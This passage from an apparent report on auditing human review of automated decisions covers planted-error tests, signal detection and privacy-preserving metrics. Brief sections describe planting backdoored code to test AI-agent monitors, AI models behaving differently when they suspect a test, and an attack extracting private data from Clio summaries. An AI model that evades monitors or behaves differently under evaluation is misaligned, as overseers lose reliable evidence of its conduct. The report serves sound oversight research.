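Coverage, override rates and review times all depend on someone approving or rejecting individual outputs. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, and its user can either approve each step or let it run and watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people choose between these in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

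As users gain experience, they approve fewer of the agent's actions but interrupt it more. People with about ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic thinks experienced users had switched from approving each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. If that is right, fewer approvals do not necessarily mean that users have become careless about oversight.

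The study supports this reading but does not prove it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that Claude Code asked for approval by default, which pushed beginners towards approving each step. Many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. The study also did not measure how many mistakes either group missed.

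Interventions can also become rarer because people have less to correct. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agency's overrides fell for a similar reason after its system improved.

An approval can be weak evidence of careful review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to take a single action, the same rate at which the agency's caseworkers agree with their system. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. People may think harder about a whole plan than about the fiftieth small request. However, most single actions are probably safe, and users can reject a sensible plan just because they prefer another, so the gap does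 not measure how carefully people read.

In a controlled test, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks, and the vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anyone judging oversight by the number of approvals would have rated the longest sessions as the most closely supervised.

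Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check that replaces most prompts, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even so, a detection rate near 14% makes it hard to believe that people carefully consider each approval.

For agents, an auditor should ask how often people intervened, what they corrected, and whether they could stop the agent in time. Anthropic argues that rules should not require people to approve every action, a position in which it has a commercial interest. It also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the result before releasing it.

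Benefit decisions are different because a caseworker usually cannot test a refusal before it reaches the applicant, and there is no long run of steps to interrupt. The agency may also need a person to make each decision so that the GDPR's limits on automated decisions don't apply. It should therefore keep individual approvals but give caseworkers enough time for each one. At present, 8.8 minutes or less per case may not be enough.

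## Testing human review with planted errors

The agency can test whether 8.8 minutes is enough by mixing recommendations it already knows are wrong into caseworkers' real cases and counting how many they catch. These known mistakes are called planted errors. Anthropic used the same method in an experiment that hid a dangerous command among permission prompts.

The agency could instead have a second person decide closed cases again, as suggested earlier, and count how many of the system's own mistakes the first caseworker had overridden. If an organisation has the staff time, this gives better evidence, because the errors are real and nobody has to deceive the caseworkers. But only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, so finding 120 wrong ones would take about 2,400 cases, or 800 hours at twenty minutes each. If the system made one mistake in a thousand, it would take 120,000 cases.

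### Running the test

The agency first has to decide which errors to test for. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) advises organisations to specify the class of error, when reviewers must catch it, and what information they will have at the time. The agency might start with mistakes about income, such as counting a payslip twice or applying last year's limit.

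The agency then needs invented applications with known answers. Two experienced people outside the test should decide each application separately, and the agency should discard any on which they disagree. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, so the file must also contain the evidence that exposes the mistake. In *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee planted 34 errors to test expert raters, then discarded 8 that lacked a clear expert consensus or that raters could not check from the material they had.

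Some of the invented applications should come with correct recommendations. They let the agency measure false alarms, and they stop caseworkers from assuming that any application that looks invented must contain an error. Suppose the agency writes 30 applications with wrong recommendations and shows each to four caseworkers, then writes 50 with correct recommendations and shows each to eight. The test produces 120 chances to catch an error and 400 chances to raise a false alarm.

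Over a quarter, each caseworker would find 13 of these files in the ordinary queue, three with wrong recommendations and ten with correct ones. Reviewing them at 8.8 minutes each would take the whole office about 76 hours, less than 1% of its yearly review time. A caseworker already meets about 19 real errors a quarter, so three more should not attract attention. At the end of the quarter, the agency would compare each decision with the known answer and count the errors caseworkers approved and the correct recommendations they rejected.

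The agency must also remove every planted case before it can affect anyone. Someone outside the review teams should keep the list of planted cases, and the case software should block letters and payments for those application numbers. The planted cases must also stay out of the agency's statistics and any data used to retrain the AI system. Changing the recommendation on a real application would be more realistic, but if the caseworker missed the change and the block failed, a real person would lose a benefit. Forensic laboratories have a similar problem, which is among eight challenges of blind testing listed in a study reported by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. Other challenges include producing realistic cases and paying for the tests.

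### Skill and suspicion

Signal detection theory combines the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into one measure of skill, so caseworkers cannot score well just by rejecting everything. It assumes that each case arouses some level of suspicion in the caseworker, who overrides the output when that level passes a threshold. Wrong outputs usually arouse more suspicion than correct ones, but the levels overlap. In the standard version, the suspicion levels for wrong and correct outputs follow bell curves of the same width.

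The measure of skill, called d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

*d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve: *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(60%) is 0.253 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and reject 5% of correct outputs therefore have a d′ of 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90. Reviewers who override at random have a d′ of 0, however often they override.

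People with the same skill can have very different thresholds. The table shows three offices, all with a d′ of 1.90, that each review the agency's 3,000 wrong and 57,000 correct recommendations. Its figures are based on the assumption that every override flips the outcome.

| When caseworkers override | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong decisions at the end |
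|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On slight suspicion | 85% | 20% | 2,560 | 11,400 | 11,840 |
| On moderate suspicion | 60% | 5% | 1,800 | 2,850 | 4,050 |
| On strong suspicion | 27% | 0.6% | 820 | 350 | 2,530 |

Approving everything would leave 3,000 wrong decisions, and only the office with the lowest detection rate leaves fewer. An auditor who looked only at detection rates would rank the three offices in exactly the wrong order.

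The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. At the agency, correct recommendations are 19 times as common as wrong ones. If misses and false alarms do equal harm, then according to a formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), caseworkers should override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a correct one. The strictest office in the table follows this rule. If an override only sent the application to a colleague for a second look, a false alarm would waste only a few minutes, and caseworkers could reasonably override on much weaker evidence.

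Software design can move the threshold too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two ways of presenting AI advice can lead to equally good results overall, yet make people want different amounts of evidence before they decide. It also finds that expertise does not protect people from this effect. The agency should therefore repeat the test after a major change to the caseworkers' screen, even if the AI system stays the same.

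### What 120 planted errors can show

Suppose the caseworkers catch 72 of the 120 planted errors, or 60%. The standard error, which measures how much that rate would typically vary by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 120), or about 4.5 percentage points. The agency can be fairly confident that its caseworkers catch between 51% and 69% of errors like these. Each caseworker's own rate is based on only three errors and has a standard error of about 28 points, so the agency learns almost nothing about that person. By pooling the results, the agency can answer the auditor's question about the whole office while collecting very little data on each caseworker.

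Those 4.5 points cover only chance variation in who caught which errors, not the possibility that the errors in the 30 wrong files were unusually easy to catch. If the agency had shown everyone the same three errors, it would still have had 120 results, but it would have learned about only three mistakes.

Suppose the caseworkers also reject 20 of the 400 correct recommendations, or 5%. Their d′ is then about 1.90, with a standard error of about 0.16. Including many correct files makes the estimate more precise. Gan and Gan calculate that in their example, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases would measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Increasing the number of correct cases to 400 lowers it to 0.16, because when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the correct cases.

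Two kinds of office could produce the 60% average. In one, every caseworker has a 60% chance of catching each error. In the other, 24 caseworkers catch everything and 16 catch nothing. Both would catch about 72 errors, but the individual scores would be spread quite differently.

| Errors caught, out of three | Caseworkers expected if everyone catches 60% | Caseworkers if 24 catch all and 16 catch none |
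|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 24 |

The figure of 2.6 is 40 caseworkers multiplied by the 6.4% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) that any one of them misses all three. To tell the two offices apart, the agency needs only a list of 40 scores, without names or codes. In the second office, a mistake about an applicant's income goes uncorrected whenever one of those 16 people gets the file. The remedy also depends on how the scores are distributed. If everyone catches 60%, the cause may be the workload or the screen layout, whereas 16 scores of zero suggest that some caseworkers have stopped reading the payslips or never learned what to look for.

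Smaller differences are much harder to detect. If half the caseworkers caught 80% of errors and half caught 40%, the agency would expect about 4.5 caseworkers to score zero instead of 2.6, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. Planting more errors for each person would help, but it would also make each person's file more revealing.

The agency should also compare the test results with its ordinary records. If caseworkers caught 60% of errors and rejected 5% of correct recommendations in ordinary cases, as they did in the test, they would override 7.75% of all recommendations, or 4,650 a year. They override only 1,800. A lower system error rate could not explain the gap, because rejecting 5% of correct recommendations would produce about 3,000 overrides even if the system made no mistakes. The caseworkers must have been more suspicious of the test files than they are of ordinary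 ones, perhaps because the invented files looked odd or because people guessed that they were taking a test. The 60% may therefore overstate the share of errors they catch in their ordinary work.

### Tests that people recognise

Airport security has used planted threats for years. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of passengers' real bags. Screeners have to spot the threat and call for a search. The threat exists only on the screen, so missing it doesn't let anything dangerous onto an aircraft.

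The images need regular maintenance. TSA may replace one that nearly everyone spots, and it reassesses those that people often miss in case they are unrealistically hard. French libraries of such images have expiry dates. *Bibliothèque d’images fictives ou d’images de menaces (TIP)* (2026), from STAC, the civil aviation authority's technical service, lists several that expire on 31 December 2026. The agency could likewise retire its invented applications after each round and show caseworkers the answers, so that the test also trains them.

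TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. Local staff ran about 6,500 of these tests a year. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the local tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap later narrowed, which officials attributed to better communication between headquarters and the airports. At the agency, team managers shouldn't run the test, because they would have the local knowledge to give it away and a reason to want a good score.

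Clinical laboratories in the US must regularly analyse samples whose contents they do not know. The rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, require the laboratory's regular staff to test these samples alongside patients' samples, using the usual methods. New York State's Wadsworth Center adds that staff must test each sample only as many times as they would a patient's. But staff know which samples are tests. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* calls such tests "open" and warns that laboratories may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, which hides the variation in their routine work. It also cites anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop other work to concentrate on the test.

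In a blind test, people do not know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center runs blind tests in six areas, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. The centre studied how evidence reached each section so that its invented cases would resemble real ones (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). The agency would need to take similar care with details such as application numbers, scanned documents and the history of phone calls with the applicant.

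It can also ask caseworkers after the quarter ends which applications they thought were invented. Suppose they suspected 40 of the 120 wrong files and caught the errors in 32 of them, but caught the errors in only 40 of the other 80. Their detection rate would be 80% on the files they suspected and 50% on the rest. The lower figure is probably closer to their ordinary performance, though it may be slightly too low because finding a strange mistake can make someone suspect a test.

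### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer may doubt an output and still let it through. *EduPanel* measured doubt and action separately. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores to plant errors. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong but not that errors had been planted. The results cover the 26 planted errors that passed screening, each at least two points off on a five-point scale.

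The experts disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with the AI's sound scores 10% of the time, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often for planted scores (21%) than for sound ones (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating.

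That is less serious than it sounds, because the experts had scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores. An expert who noticed a planted error and kept the original rating had often done the right thing. At the agency, however, the system's recommendation takes effect unless a caseworker changes it. A caseworker who noticed the duplicate payslip but clicked "approve" would leave the applicant with a wrong refusal.

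The agency should therefore score the final decision and, in a small follow-up, ask reviewers whether they had doubts about the errors they approved. If many did, making overrides quicker or telling managers to stop discouraging overrides would help more than training reviewers to spot mistakes.

### With and without an automated checker

Many organisations put software between the AI system and the reviewer to flag likely mistakes. Testing reviewers only with this checker switched on cannot show how much they contribute, or what would happen if the checker failed. Gan and Gan recommend testing the same reviewers with and without the checker, and testing the checker alone on the same cases.

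In a simulated organisation, reviewers catch 50% of errors alone and 91% with the checker, with a 5% false-alarm rate in both cases. The checker alone would catch about 80% at the same rate. The model assumes that reviewers and checker draw on independent evidence, so the squares of their sensitivities (d′) add up. Reviewers alone have a d′ of 1.645 and the checker alone has 2.5, so together they should reach √(1.645² + 2.5²), or about 2.99. If real reviewers with the checker caught only 80%, they would be adding nothing to it. They might be deferring to its flags or noticing the same things it does.

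Repeating the test on new cases can also reveal that the checker no longer works well. If the checker's own d′ falls, the cases may have changed in ways it cannot handle, even though it still appears to run normally.

A good checker can erode the skills of the staff who back it up. In another part of the simulation, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% at an organisation with the weakest. The better checker makes human skill less valuable from day to day, so the first organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the checkers fail, its staff initially catch only 21.5% of errors, while staff at the other organisation catch 75%. The gap shrinks to six percentage points after ten periods of retraining, but people whose cases come up in the first few periods still get the weaker review.

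These are model results, and it remains unclear how quickly skills fade in ordinary office work. The closest real-world evidence Gan and Gan cite comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI that helps find growths, doctors working without it found at least one target growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or doctors' effort could explain part of the fall.

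One possible safeguard is to adapt the licensing rules for US nuclear reactor operators. To keep an active licence, operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. All operators also take an annual operating test. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for reviewers, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests, and supervised work for anyone below the minimum. The agency could set aside time for everyone to practise unaided without identifying anyone, but it would have to identify the reviewers who need supervision.

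Small tests are poor at detecting a gradual loss of skill. If the agency compared two yearly rounds of 120 planted errors, the difference would have a standard error of about 6.3 points, so a fall from 60% to 55% could easily be chance. Only a drop of about 12 points, or several years of falling results, would justify much concern.

### Planted flaws at AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test the people who oversee their in-house agents by planting errors throughout the agents' work. A company would plant flaws such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, then report the share that got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research has already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but the report found no published test of the human reviewers who come after them.

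Companies should also publish the result for each stage. Suppose monitors flag 80 of 100 planted flaws and reviewers act on 48 of those. The company could say that its monitors missed only 20 flaws, even though 52 went uncorrected. Reporting that reviewers acted on only 60% of the flagged flaws would show that the company needed to improve its human review as well as its monitors.

A planted flaw that nobody catches could end up in working software, so the company would need a separate record of each planted flaw and an automatic way to stop it before anyone used the code.

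The report also proposes planting flawed proposals among the decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and counting how many people reject. This would address rubber-stamping where it could do the most damage, but the rejection rate would be hard to measure because a company might make only a few such decisions a year. With five planted proposals, a 60% rejection rate would have a standard error of 22 points, and everyone would know which executives had approved the flawed ones. It would also be difficult to fake a proposal for a major deployment without the people involved finding out. A confidential exercise with realistic past proposals would be more practical, although executives would know it was a test.

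Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that planted-error tests probably overstate detection in real work, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A poor result is therefore more convincing than a good one.

### Objections to planting errors

Planting errors deceives staff, who may lose trust in an employer that does it secretly. The agency can avoid most of the deception by announcing the programme, its purpose and the rough number of cases, and keeping secret only which applications are planted. Caseworkers might then be more careful than usual, which would inflate the result, but a year-round test would give them a reason to stay careful all year. TSA uses its projected threats partly for this purpose. Some deception would remain, and caseworkers could reasonably resent spending time on an invented family's hardship while real applicants wait. The agency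 should count those hours as work and reduce other targets to match.

A more serious limitation is that the test covers only the errors someone thought to plant. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The study did not measure false alarms and tested only software, but people may have similar trouble with omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI in legal work, argues that nothing in an output points to what is missing, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work.

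The agency's system might overlook a disability supplement that an applicant is entitled to. The recommendation would look complete, and only a caseworker who started from the medical evidence would notice. The agency can plant omissions like this one and choose other errors from successful appeals and from cases that a second person has decided again. It should report only what it tested, for instance that caseworkers catch 60% of planted income errors, not that they catch 60% of all errors. Planting errors in individual files doesn't test whether anyone would notice that the system refuses too many people from one district. To test that, the agency could give its analyst a weekly report with an invented pattern in it.

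The last objection is that managers will use the results to discipline people. TSA requires extra training for screeners whose monthly score on projected threats falls below a target. That may be justified where a single miss could be fatal, but the agency's test of 40 caseworkers is far too small to support it. Even if all the caseworkers were equally good, two or three would probably miss all three of their planted errors through bad luck. To measure each person's detection rate with a standard error of 10 points, the agency would need about 24 planted errors per caseworker, or 960 in total, and would create the kind of individual performance file it was trying to avoid.

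If the scores suggest that 16 people catch nothing, the agency still has to act. It can train the whole office, reduce caseloads and test again. The software can also show each caseworker their own results privately before it deletes the link between scores and people. Those who missed everything can then ask for help without a manager seeing their score.

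## Reporting group figures without exposing individuals

The agency gets a detection rate for the whole office from the planted-error test and an override rate for each team from its case records. These are aggregate metrics, which describe a group without showing any individual's result. To protect caseworkers, the agency will probably first consider a minimum group size, such as never reporting a figure for fewer than five people.

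### How group totals give people away

Suppose a report for March shows 24 overrides for a team of eight. The team's manager then filters it to staff with at least a year's service, which excludes one newcomer, and the total drops to 15. Subtracting one total from the other shows that the newcomer made nine overrides. Both groups have more than five people, so the rule does not prevent this. A higher minimum would not help much, because anyone with one total for all 40 caseworkers and another for 39 of them could do the same subtraction.

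This is called differencing, and it can also reveal a figure the agency has withheld. If it hides the total for a team that has shrunk to four people but publishes totals for the other teams and the whole office, readers can subtract to find the missing number. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example from conversations with its chatbot. In a group of 100 conversations, users' frustration was low in 70% and medium in 29%, so it must have been high in the remaining one. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. That is reasonable when the users don't know each other, but in a team of eight, colleagues could often guess who the one person was.

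Sometimes a single total is enough. If a team of eight catches none of its 24 planted errors, every member caught none.

Under draft anonymisation guidelines from the EDPB (2026), the joint board of European data protection authorities, data may count as anonymous if they contain no combination of details unique to one person, nobody can link them to other information about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual. According to the law firm Freshfields, the last test also covers details about an outlier that someone could deduce from group statistics. The newcomer's nine overrides would probably fail this test, since they could affect how the manager treats that person.

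The agency can make differencing harder by fixing the groups in advance, removing the filters, and withholding a second team's figure whenever it withholds one. It can also round totals to the nearest ten, so that both 24 and 15 become 20. These rules take little effort, and they may be enough if the agency publishes one table a year. But nobody can prove that they are enough, because that depends on what readers already know and what the agency publishes later.

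### Adding numbers without seeing them

Another approach is to avoid collecting individual numbers. With secure aggregation, a server can compute the sum of many people's numbers without having access to each person's number. If three caseworkers caught 2, 3 and 1 of their planted errors, the server would get only the total, 6.

1. Each pair of computers agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 999. The first and second caseworkers' computers share 412, the first and third share 870, and the second and third share 239.
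2. In each pair, one computer adds the secret number to its caseworker's result and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, as a clock does at 12.
3. The computers send 284, 830 and 892 to the server. To the server, each looks like a random number.
4. The server adds them to get 2,006 and drops the thousands. The secret numbers have cancelled out, which leaves the true total of 6.

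Real systems also need a way to recover if a computer drops out halfway, because its secret numbers would no longer cancel.

Caseworkers do not have to trust the server with their results, but they do have to trust the software the agency installs on their computers and trust that the other participants are genuine. If the agency controlled the other two computers, it would know all the secret numbers and could recover the third result. Secure aggregation also does not prevent differencing, in which a server collects a sum from eight people, then from seven of them, and subtracts to find the eighth person's number.

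The agency's more basic problem is that its case software already records every decision. Hiding a caseworker's overrides from one server achieves little if another has a copy. Secure aggregation is more useful for information that exists only on caseworkers' computers, such as the results of a private practice test. Several agencies could also use it to calculate a joint detection rate without showing one another their individual rates.

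### Adding noise on each device

Suppose the agency wants to know how many caseworkers approved at least one application last month without opening it. Caseworkers who do not trust the server or their colleagues can have their own computers blur their answers before sending them.

1. Each caseworker enters a true yes or no.
2. The computer keeps that answer with a probability of 73% and otherwise reverses it.
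3. The server receives the result, which may be false, and counts the yeses.
4. The agency corrects the count for the reversals it expects.

If ten of the 40 caseworkers enter yes, the server will receive about 15.4 yeses on average, 7.3 from those ten and 8.1 from the other 30. The agency subtracts 27% of 40 from 15.4 and divides by 0.46 to get ten.

A caseworker whose computer sent a yes can truthfully say that the computer may have changed it from a no. Caseworkers don't need to trust anything beyond their own computers, but the agency gets a less accurate estimate. The reversals alone give the estimated share of yeses a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a true share of 25% could easily look like 10% or 40%.

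An organisation can reduce that error by combining the two methods. Each computer adds a small amount of noise, and secure aggregation hides everything except the noisy total. Caseworkers then have to trust that enough of their colleagues' computers add their share of the noise.

### What differential privacy limits

In this example, a yes is 73/27, or about 2.7 times, as likely to come from someone who entered yes as from someone who entered no. Differential privacy sets a limit on that kind of ratio. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give a standard definition. A method *M* has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ in one record, and for any set of possible results *E*,

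*Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ*

The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, which is zero in the agency's calculations below. At an epsilon of 1, one record can make any published result at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain caseworker missed all three planted errors. If the method protects everything about that caseworker, the published figure can raise the manager's estimate to at most about 73%. An epsilon of 0.1 would limit it to about 52%, while an epsilon of 5 would let it rise above 99%. These limits hold even if the manager knows every other caseworker's score, which no minimum group size can guarantee.

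An organisation that already holds the data can use the Laplace mechanism. It calculates the true figure and adds random noise, usually small but occasionally large. The probability of a given amount of noise *z* is proportional to *e^(−|z|/b)*, where

*b = Δ / ε*

and Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one record could change the true figure. If a record moves the true figure by Δ, the probability of any published number changes by a factor of at most *e^(Δ/b)*, which equals *e^ε*. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × *b*.

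With this method, caseworkers have to trust the agency, which still has their exact results. The noise protects them only from people who read the published figure.

The strength of that protection depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one decision, changing it alters the year's total of 1,800 overrides by one. At an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4 overrides, so the agency could publish an almost exact total. But that noise hides little more than whether a caseworker overrode one particular application. A caseworker's record of nine overrides differs from a record of none by nine decisions, so the limit on the ratio between those two cases rises to *e⁹*, or about 8,100.

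To protect a caseworker, all of that caseworker's decisions have to count as one record. All 1,500 decisions could then change at once, so the noise has to be 1,500 times as large as when each decision is its own record, with a standard deviation of about 2,120 overrides. An agency could truthfully advertise "differential privacy with epsilon 1" under either definition of a record, so caseworkers should ask which one it uses.

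### Forty caseworkers at epsilon 1

The office's detection rate is the average of 40 individual rates, each between 0% and 100%. Changing one caseworker's results can move the average by at most 100/40, or 2.5 points. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.5, or 3.5 points. The table applies the same calculation to the other figures.

| Figure published at epsilon 1 | Most that one caseworker can change it | Standard deviation of the noise |
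|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, all 40 caseworkers | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Detection rate, team of eight | 12.5 points | 17.7 points |
| Override rate, all 40 caseworkers | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Override rate, all 40 caseworkers, individual rates capped at 10% | 0.25 points | 0.35 points |

The agency can accept the noise in the first row because the test, with only 120 planted errors, already has a standard error of 4.5 points. The noise is independent of that sampling error, so the two combine as squares, and the total is √(4.5² + 3.5²), or about 5.7 points. If the caseworkers caught 60%, the agency could say that the true rate is probably between 49% and 71%, compared with 51% to 69% without the noise.

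The detection rate reported for a team of eight is useless, because a team that caught 60% could easily appear to have caught 40% or 80%. The agency would do better not to publish team detection rates.

Noise of 3.5 points is also too large for an override rate of 3%, since it would make the published rate negative about 15% of the time. The agency can reduce the noise by capping each caseworker's override rate at 10% before averaging. One person can then change the average by at most 0.25 points, and 95% of the time the noise is smaller than 0.75 points. The agency has to choose the cap without looking at this year's individual rates, because a cap chosen to fit them could reveal something about the highest one.

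Capping hides outliers. Suppose one caseworker overrides 40% of their recommendations, or 600 a year, while the other 39 make 1,200 overrides between them. With the cap, the 600 count as 150, and the published rate centres on 2.25% instead of 3%. An auditor would probably want to know that one caseworker rejects so many recommendations, but the published rate won't show it because it is designed to hide individuals.

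Noise also gives an agency a new way to cheat. It could draw the noise ten times and publish the most flattering result, which would typically add more than five points to its reported detection rate. Someone outside the agency should therefore supply the random number, and the agency should use it only once. Every reader should get the same noisy figure, because a reader who collected 100 versions with fresh noise could average most of the noise away.

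### Twelve reports a year

Publishing more often weakens the protection, because epsilons add up when the figures describe the same people. Twelve monthly override rates at an epsilon of 1 each give a total of 12 for the year. The limit on the ratio is then about 163,000, which is too high to guarantee much protection.

To keep the year's total at 1, the agency would have to give each month an epsilon of 1/12, which makes the noise 12 times as large. Even with the cap, the monthly override rate would have noise of 4.2 points, more than the rate itself. Averaging all 12 months would reduce that to 1.2 points, still much more than the 0.35 points in a single annual figure. The monthly epsilons add up because the same caseworkers are in the data every month. They would not add up if the agency protected only individual decisions, because each decision belongs to one month.

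Different figures about the same people also share the total epsilon. If the agency published a detection rate and a false-alarm rate from one test and gave each an epsilon of 0.5, the noise in the detection rate would double to 7.1 points. An annual detection rate for the whole office is therefore a better use of a small epsilon than a dashboard. The agency can still report planned review hours per case every month without noise.

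An average needs less noise as the group grows. With 4,000 reviewers, the detection rate would need only 0.035 points of noise at the same epsilon. Differential privacy is therefore much more practical for a company that analyses millions of conversations than for an office of 40.

### Clio and a version with mathematical limits

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude without people reading them. An organisation could use something similar to summarise the reasons that reviewers write for their decisions. Clio works in four main steps:

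1. An AI model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again with instructions to omit private information.
4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

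Anthropic audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in Clio's final descriptions. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a formal guarantee such as differential privacy is difficult to apply to a system that produces detailed text. Clio's privacy depends on settings, such as minimum group sizes, and on AI models following instructions.

According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company uses a separate version of Clio for safety work, and a small number of authorised staff can link its results back to individual accounts. That may be justified for catching abuse, but it gives reviewers reason to worry that an employer could change the settings of a tool for studying groups so that it identifies individuals.

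Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research teams study its results. Each team's results were based on about 250,000 conversations, but the researchers saw only group descriptions and counts. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published results. They identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

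In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attacker, who could add conversations to the data. They ran their own copy of Clio on real public chats mixed with invented medical ones, and assumed that the attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom. With one family of AI models, the attacker extracted the target's disease from 65% of the medical chats, and nearly every answer was right. With Claude models, which are closer to Anthropic's own set-up, the figure was 17%. In a related test, Clio's automated privacy check flagged none of 163 descriptions that revealed a disease.

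The danger to an ordinary Claude user is probably much smaller. Those tests used about 1,000 chats. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, the attack succeeded on only 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because outsiders don't know in advance when a study will take place or what questions it will cover. A workplace offers less protection, because a team manager at the agency would know the reporting period and a lot about each caseworker, and might be able to add entries to the records.

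Liu and colleagues built Urania at Google as an alternative with a formal privacy guarantee. It picks keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, then adds noise to the group sizes and keyword counts. An AI model writes each group's description using only the most common keywords, not the conversations. Urania's total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for forming the groups, counting the conversations in them and choosing the keywords.

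Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. At an epsilon of 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the AI models. For Clio, the figure in the same comparison was 100%. At an epsilon of 50, Urania's range was 58% to 100%. Both epsilon values are very high, and Annamalai and colleagues warn that they would probably give inadequate protection in the worst case. Kairouz also helped create Urania, but the paper reports Urania's weaknesses openly. Its descriptions leave out some details, including some topics, and its guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a user has said. At the agency, a similar guarantee would protect a single decision but not the caseworker.

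Google has used Urania in research on how people create and edit images with AI. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) states that the summaries will not contain private data even if the keywords do. This is slightly overstated, because differential privacy limits the risk of a leak but does not remove it. Still, Urania's privacy protection is mainly mathematical, and outsiders can judge it if they know the epsilon and what counts as a record.

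Reports that hide individuals can also be harder to check. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. An auditor who received only AI-written summaries of caseworkers' reasons would have the same difficulty.

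### Names in Microsoft's reports

Microsoft's workplace products show why it matters who can change a privacy setting. In November 2020 the company released Productivity Score, a dashboard for organisations that use its Microsoft 365 office software. It showed administrators how many days in the past 28 each named employee had used email, chat and other tools. Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher, criticised it as a tool for workplace surveillance. On 1 December Microsoft said it would remove the names and report these measures only for the whole organisation.

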